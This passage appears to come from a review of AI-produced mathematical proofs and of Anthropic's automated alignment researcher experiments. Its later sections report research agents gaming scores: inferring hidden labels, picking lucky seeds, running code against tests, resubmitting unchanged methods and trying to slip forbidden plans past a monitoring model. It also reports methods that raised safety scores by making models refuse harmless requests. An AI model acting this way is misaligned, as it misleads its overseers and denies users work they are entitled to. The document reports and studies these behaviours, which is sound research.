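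Correlation can ruin the result without changing any single judge's accuracy. Imagine that a fifth of the questions mislead every judge, and that on the rest the judges vote independently and are right 75% of the time. Each judge is still right on 60% of questions ($0.8 \times 0.75$). The majority is now wrong on at least 20% of them, however many judges vote. Milder correlation is also costly. If the correlation between any two judges' votes is $\rho$, the average of $n$ votes is as variable as the average of

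$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 231 judges are worth fewer than ten. If the judges are copies of one language model with slightly different prompts, the correlation could easily be higher than that, and somebody has to measure it.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from definitions and results it has already checked. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, and a reviewer doesn't have to look for gaps in the proof.

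A user can easily cheat in Lean by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean gives only a warning for `sorry` and processes the rest of the file. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals both tricks, so a reviewer should always run it.

Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In the judge example, an agent might define "the majority fails" as "every judge votes wrongly". The probability of that is $0.4^n$, which is far below $\exp(-0.02n)$, so Lean would accept the theorem even though it doesn't bound the probability that a majority votes wrongly. Or the agent might enter each judge's accuracy as 60 instead of 0.6. No judge can meet that assumption, because a probability can't exceed 1, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about the judges.

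This happens with real problems too. Erdős problem 123, one of many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, takes three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. It asks whether every large enough integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form $a^k b^l c^m$, none of which divides another. As worded, the problem allows $a = b = c = 1$. Every number of the required form is then 1, so the answer is trivially no. The AI project Star Fleet Math proved the version in which all three numbers are greater than 1, which is labelled the "intended statement" in its Lean file. An agent that took the wording literally could have settled the problem in one line without learning anything about the intended question.

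At scale, such mismatches become the main thing left to check. Left to Solve is a website that invites people to use their agents on any of 45,232 open problems and checks the resulting proofs by machine. News reports on 1 December 2026 said 2,616 had been solved. A sceptical blog post, Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), objects that thousands of accepted entries still need a further decision and that many addressed the wrong question.

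OpenAI's much stronger collection has the same gap. In October 2026, the company released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

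Comparing statements is still much less work than reading proofs. The judge lemma needs perhaps a dozen lines of definitions. A theorem about debate needs more, because the file has to define what a debater is, what the judge can see and what counts as a correct verdict, and an error in any of these definitions can make the theorem irrelevant. One remedy is for an expert to settle the formal statement before any agent starts. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a benchmark built this way. It contains 68 open Erdős problems selected by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Agents receive each problem already formalized in Lean and have to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget.

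### Few documented cases in alignment

There seems to be only one clear documented case of AI-written proofs in alignment theory, a 2026 post on superposition that credits its mathematics to Claude Opus 4.6. The post is about what it means, in concrete terms, for a model to represent exponentially more concepts than it has dimensions.

The textbook argument for that claim is a good example of a lemma with a known route, and it uses Hoeffding's inequality again. Choose $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions by setting every coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ with a coin flip. The cosine of the angle between two of them is a sum of $d$ independent terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$, so the probability that its size reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. Adding up their probabilities shows that some choice of directions keeps every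 pair below $\varepsilon$ as long as

$$N \le \exp\left(\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{4}\right)$$

For $d = 768$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this allows about 32 million directions. Whether a trained model arranges its concepts this way is a separate question, as is whether the judges are independent.

Theorists may well use models for such steps far more often than they disclose, but one case is not enough to judge how reliable the models are. The useful evidence therefore comes from mathematics in general.

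### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests that working mathematicians run with lemmas from their unpublished research. The contributors already have proofs, but none are online, so a model can't look them up. The first ten problems came out on 5 February 2026, and the solutions followed nine days later.

The organisers had tried the problems on publicly available models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident proof for all ten, and two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. Another problem came closest to testing whether models can complete a proof when the strategy is known, because an archived copy of an author's website contained a sketch of the proof. The models still couldn't complete it.

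OpenAI also entered an unreleased model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had first counted problem 2 as a success but later withdrew it. Nobody formally graded the first batch. Staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions of some proofs and chose the best of several attempts, so the five proofs weren't entirely the model's own work.

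The organisers therefore ran the next tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. Two or three expert referees reviewed each solution as they would a journal submission, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The third batch, in October, scored correctness, exposition and citation separately, and deducted points for wrong answers so that a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly.

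| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The participants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who checked the proofs | The organisers and informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees | 30 expert reviewers |
| Best result out of 10 | 2 for public models; at least 5 by OpenAI's own estimate | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Problems that at least one system solved | No official count | 7 | 10 |

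ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that calls OpenAI's models many times, was the best system in June and October. It had nine successes in October, which First Proof (2026) describes as two more than before, implying seven in June. *ProofCouncil*, the developers' paper, counts six in June. GPT-6 Astra solved seven in October without a scaffold and cost $36 for the whole set, against $1,888 for ProofCouncil. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every submission.

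*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems is also a small sample. But the rise from two to nine in eight months is too large to explain by luck or easier questions, especially since the later batches allowed longer proofs (up to 8 and then 12 pages, compared with 5 in February).

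First Proof mostly tests whether a model can find a proof strategy. For the June batch, the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, and tried to exclude any that a standard approach or a closely related published proof would solve. A model that passes can presumably also follow a strategy it is given. The referees' reports support this. Problem 2 resembled one that its author had solved before, and three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the earlier proof to the new setting. No system made real progress on problem 4, which was in metric geometry.

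The reports also describe several proofs that gave the routine parts in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step with only a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. Human authors usually spend the most space on the hard part, so a reader who uses length to find it will look in the wrong place. Some solutions to problem 2 copied wording and even labels from the author's earlier paper without citing it. Citation had improved by October, but the reviewers judged it adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

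Repeated attempts help a great deal when results are easy to check. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents 100 research-level questions with known answers, compiled by 49 mathematicians. One attempt by each of five models left 41 unsolved. Giving three of the models 20 attempts each cut this to 16, and three attempts by two models that reason for longer left 2. A right answer among 20 can be found with an answer key, but somebody has to read all 20 written proofs unless they are in Lean.

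### Did theory lag behind experiments?

In March 2026, Africa tentatively estimated that well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning. The main evidence was that the best models scored about 50% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and about 46% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of substantial software tasks. Africa concluded from these similar scores that scoped theory was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering, and therefore harder than specified engineering.

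Africa expected near-complete automation of specified empirical work between September 2026 and March 2027. Adding the lag gives a range of March 2027 to March 2028 for theory.

Mathematics moved faster than that. On FrontierMath's fourth tier, which Africa describes as research problems that take about a week, the best model had scored 37.5% in March. By 12 September, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). These results measure different things, since the March score is for one model and the September result counts any success by any model. But Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated.

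One theorist's experience illustrates the pace of progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a 2016 proof that a quantity in quantum information theory shrinks at a polynomial rate, which left open whether it shrinks exponentially. Yuen gave the question to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI sent Yuen a solution.

Agents still fail at a lot of specified empirical work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems in October but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers in PaperBenchX. The comparison is rough, because reproducing a paper involves specialist software and dozens of separate requirements. Still, it doesn't suggest that agents are worse at theory than at empirical work, and they may well be better at finding proofs.

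Africa's estimate may hold up better for the rest of a theorist's job. Africa also relayed the argument that theoretical computer science is slow to automate because the step of turning a messy situation into an abstract problem is hard to verify. FrontierMath and First Proof don't test this step because both supply the abstract problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

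### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved a conjecture for which nobody had a complete strategy. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 to find out whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers. They already had a plan for showing that they can't:

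1. If a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most $2T$. Other researchers had proved this in 1998.
2. An ordinary computer finds a bit with a large influence on the polynomial, reads that bit and puts its value into the formula.
3. It repeats this until no bit has much influence. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the computer can predict the quantum algorithm's answer for most inputs.

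The plan works only if every polynomial that varies has an influential bit. More precisely, the conjecture is that any polynomial of degree $d$ and variance $v$ with values between 0 and 1 has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of $v/d$, regardless of the number of bits.

To compute a bit's influence, flip the bit, square the change in the polynomial's value and average over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

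$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes $f$ by 0.2 when $x_2$ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is $0.04/2 = 0.02$. The influence of $x_2$ is also 0.02, and that of $x_3$ is 0.01. An ordinary computer would read $x_4$ first.

For 17 years, the larger theorem had a known strategy except for the lemma at its centre. Experts built research programmes around the conjecture and proved many special cases. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. PSI then ran its research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof during the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

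Finding that proof was open-ended work in Africa's sense, because the agent had to choose the intermediate statements as well as prove them. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, organise the argument around four main steps and relate them to earlier work, including a conjecture of Lovett and Zhang and a lemma of Reimer. Some of the ingredients were already known, but no person had put them together. In comments published by PSI, the same theorists wrote that everything comes together "in a rather magical way".

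OpenAI's October collection has similar cases. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique from ergodic theory in two solutions to seemingly unrelated problems. A known technique can thus appear in a proof whose strategy nobody knew. This makes it harder to separate carrying out a strategy from finding one, and it suggests that a researcher who specifies the strategy in too much detail may now rule out a better one.

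### Human understanding

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, written two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) accepted the proof without yet understanding it, citing the Lean certificate and the fact that human experts had gone over the proof and understood it. The certificate alone would show that the conjecture is true, provided the formal statement is right. But people need an explanation to use the ideas elsewhere or to judge what the theorem means for quantum computing. Blanc and colleagues wrote one for other experts, accepting weaker numerical bounds to make the key ideas easier to see.

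STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because such explanations are now harder to come by than proofs. Its organisers write in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. For the 2027 conference,

- each author may appear on at most five submissions;
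- submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and all the authors must be human;
- authors must disclose any substantial use of AI;
- an author has to present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

The video is the most direct test of an author's understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

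STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At three reviews per paper, that would mean about 5,000 reviews, or roughly 50 for each of the 99 committee members without outside help. A Lean certificate can spare reviewers some of the checking, but they still have to decide whether the statement is the right one, whether the result matters and whether anything in the proof is new.

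AI can help with this reading too. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while working through the proof, and STOC lets reviewers use models as long as the reviewers evaluate the papers themselves.

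## Improving a fixed alignment score

PSI's system received a precise statement and had to prove it. Some alignment researchers now give agents experimental problems in a similar form. People choose the problem and a score, and the agents may use any method within the rules to raise the score.

Improving a fixed alignment score is a borderline case of specified execution. People fix the goal but not the method, and Africa would count the search for a method as open-ended work. In other respects, the task resembles training an SAE with given settings. A program computes the score, so results can be compared without debate, and the agent can use each score to decide what to try next. An agent with poor judgment about methods can partly compensate by testing many of them. Chanin's search for better SAEs worked this way with one agent. Anthropic ran two larger experiments in 2026 with teams of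 agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs).

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment is about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, standing in for the human supervisors, labels some training data with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. If the larger model simply imitates the labels, it will repeat the mistakes. But it may already have learned enough about the task to infer what the labels are meant to indicate and ignore many of the errors.

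Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Their measure of success is **performance gap recovered** (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

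Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. With the made-up percentages above, accuracy would rise from 64.6% to 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

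Each agent had its own sandbox, a forum for sharing results and a place to store code. A remote server held the correct labels and returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and got a little less than three times the human score.

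In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents more detailed instructions, which required them to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test and then train the full model, in that order. Agents that chose their own steps did better, because they often ran a small experiment to test an idea's main assumption before starting a full run. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison at full scale.

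The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that worked on those test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

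### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher's label as evidence about the right answer instead of as the answer itself.

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the two responses. The average gives the student's own opinion, and the spread shows how stable it is.
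2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. No correct labels are available, so the method chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. These rates can depend on how confident the teacher is and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then use the trained student's opinions to repeat the estimate. The method does this twice.

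Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher's label is B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

The method therefore favours A despite the label. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.21, and the method mostly follows the label.

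A theorist could have thought of this, and Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive. They also say they needed far less time to understand and check the ideas than they would have needed to come up with similar ones.

### Other tasks and production training

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers are correct and whether code is correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

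EM Posterior had a similar problem when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model had only weak preferences between the responses in the production data. In the example above, a student with no preference would start at 50%, so the method would accept the label of any teacher that is right more than half the time, and the labels would hardly change. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might help, since they only tried having it answer with a single letter.

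The method that had no significant effect in production was EM Posterior, according to the technical post. It scored 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method and Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one. The production trial is therefore evidence that a good result on small models may not transfer, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring method fails.

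### Shortcuts in the April experiment

The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning anything from the weak teacher. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, which defeats the purpose of the experiment because it stands in for situations where no such tests exist. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and they used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels.

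Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, although they had worked hard to remove exploitable patterns from the data. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

Separate test data didn't always expose the shortcuts. For mathematics and code, the researchers set aside test questions from a different source or at a higher difficulty, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. For example, the most common answer is often right on new mathematics problems as well. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search, and they recommend testing any discovered method on an entirely new dataset.

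### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems closer to the everyday work of making models safer (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each problem, the agents had to train a small open model to stop misbehaving in a particular way.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Model to train |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
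| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
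| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Each run began with four agents surveying the literature and writing a short guide to every relevant method they found. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

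1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training text from the agent itself or any larger model. A second check compares the code with the paper.
3. The code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns the scores.
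5. The agent posts its results and code where the other four can use them.

The agents had to submit a trained model, whereas in April they submitted a list of predictions. They never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked them from reading the data for an additional held-out benchmark.

### Why one failed benchmark gives a score of zero

The agents' score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator computed how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

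$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

This works like PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. Its score is $(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$. If the third benchmark didn't improve at all, the score would be zero, while an ordinary average would only fall from 0.57 to 0.53. The score is also zero if any benchmark gets worse. An agent therefore can't do well by improving the easy benchmarks and neglecting the hardest one.

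In a side experiment, one team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark as its score. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains didn't carry over to other benchmarks either. Some of their methods raised the score by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

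In another side experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how much the agents gained from being free to choose the method. They restricted some of the agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

| What the agents could use | Best score on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
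| The same, plus a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

With public data only, the best method closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, which kept the overall score low. The best unrestricted method added a step that pushed the model's internal activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model on the less sycophantic answers this produced. If people had specified supervised fine-tuning in advance, the agents would have missed most of the improvement. Each variant had only one run, so the small difference between the first two rows means little.

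### Results on tests the agents hadn't seen

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which tested the same weakness in a different setting. For example, agents working on hallucination never saw the benchmark of edited summaries later used to test their methods. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

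Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, in which one model improvises conversations and another scores them. Petri was a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark, which they had already used to choose among the leading methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

However, a higher score on the benchmarks didn't always mean better behaviour in the Petri audits. For each of two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard. Petri's judge scored them from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer.

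| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the top method did no better than the mid-ranked one, and the method near the bottom made the model worse even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. Chen and colleagues say that four methods are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down. But for these two failures, the later hours of hill-climbing seem to have added little safety.

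Anthropic has released the code for both experiments. No outside team appears to have published a replication of either one so far.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake.

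The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. This put them at a severe disadvantage, because a single benchmark can reduce the score to zero. An agent that got a zero could look at the separate scores, find the benchmark responsible and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. As in AlphaEvolve's search for probes, luck inflates the best score more when there are more attempts. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for dividing the work so that agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

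The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human score they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents averaged 85% over several runs, while the average human proposal scored 20%. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Those two deception methods were quite similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question, using its own answers as training examples. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

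In a fairer test of human ideas, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human proposal each and let the agents improve it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to propose a method, at least for failures with an extensive literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach.

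The low cost of agents strengthens the case for using them this way. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, the price of about six and a half hours of a researcher's work, excluding GPU time.

### The capability check

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, such as those on format or length. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

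That rule allows large losses. The instruction-following test has 200 prompts, so each interval extends roughly 6 points in either direction, and the two intervals can touch even if the score falls by about 12 points.

The paper's appendix shows that instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points for the five methods that address prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The mathematics score also fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and 5 for the social-bias method, while general knowledge held steady or improved for eight of the ten. Any one of the falls in instruction-following could be noise, but ten out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance, even though some of the failures share a target model and therefore a baseline.

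Both models answer the same 200 prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably have detected smaller losses. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, says that the reported method "preserves general capability", while the fuller paper says "largely preserves".

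### How often research agents cheated

After each run, a monitoring model read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked anything suspicious and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 entries (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it built training data to resemble a benchmark or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

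The true rate could be higher, because the 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that later models might not. Other evidence suggests that automatic monitors miss some cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can locate reward hacking by research agents, and found that current models don't do it well enough.

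Cheating rates also depend on the model and the task. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents train small models to do well on standard benchmarks. Most agents understood that they mustn't train on test data and looked for other data. But in 12 runs on one benchmark, BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max cheated with three of the four models it had to train. According to a summary in *BAITBENCH* (2026), cheating in that study included training on the test set and downloading a model that somebody else had already trained to follow instructions.

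These figures don't give a general cheating rate for research agents. For example, Chen and colleagues counted resubmitting in the hope of a better score as cheating, while the April experiment allowed unlimited submissions. Chen and colleagues also used a reviewer that could block a method before it ran, which may have prevented some attempts and made others less obvious.

### Larger models and excessive refusals

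Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the team also had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once, from misinformation to emotional reliance. The score came from Petri. Two groups of 12 agents each spent a week on the task, one training a 32-billion-parameter model and the other a 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent had eight H100 GPUs, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours per group.

The untrained models were already close to the best score on most of the ten measures, so a plain geometric mean would be too harsh. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over only the $m$ measures that improved and multiplied it by $m/10$. If a method closes 40% of the gap on nine measures and leaves the tenth unchanged, it scores $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, whereas a plain geometric mean would give zero.

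Both groups improved all ten measures, and trade-offs between the measures were mostly small. The main trade-off was with helpfulness. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100, while a rejected method scored 48.0 but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that group, 69 involved excessive refusals.

Even the winning method only just met the limit on refusals, and so did the winner on the larger model. One would expect this from hill-climbing, because if refusing a little more raises the safety score, the search will favour methods that refuse as often as the limit allows. The final model therefore depends on the limits people choose as well as on the score.

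### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these experiments used a strong agent to improve a much weaker model. But to automate alignment, a lab would eventually need an existing model to help align its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by using Claude Sonnet 5 to help align an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8. The two were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The checkpoint had been trained on some alignment data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

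Claude Sonnet 5 could only create training data this time, because the researchers had fixed the training method to limit the resources each attempt used. It tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after all of its alignment training, reached 72%.

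Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because a released model has to behave well in far more situations than these ten failures cover. The 65% is also the best result from more than 50 attempts, measured with the same kind of audit that guided the search. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, this result is a better sign that agents can help align a production-scale model than the one in April, when EM Posterior made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

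### What people still supplied

Human researchers chose the ten failures, partly because good benchmarks for them already existed. Another stated reason was that errors in research without such benchmarks are harder to catch and could be dangerous. The researchers also chose target models with plenty of room to improve. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 responses to check that the labels were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question.

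They also wrote the rules, including the ban on copying a stronger model and the limits on capability loss. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* argues that researchers could set up similar problems in other areas, such as AI control and monitoring, but that a carelessly designed environment encourages reward hacking. Much of this design work comes from seeing agents exploit an earlier version, as the changes between April and August show.

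Agents can already build benchmarks, but the results are better when people tell them in detail what to build. Li and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents, revising each one up to ten times. They then tested Claude Opus 5 on the best version:

| Guidance from people | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|
| None; the agent chose the subject | 98.0 |
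| One sentence asking for a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections | 83.1 |
| A detailed plan for the same test, with a list of sources | 65.9 |

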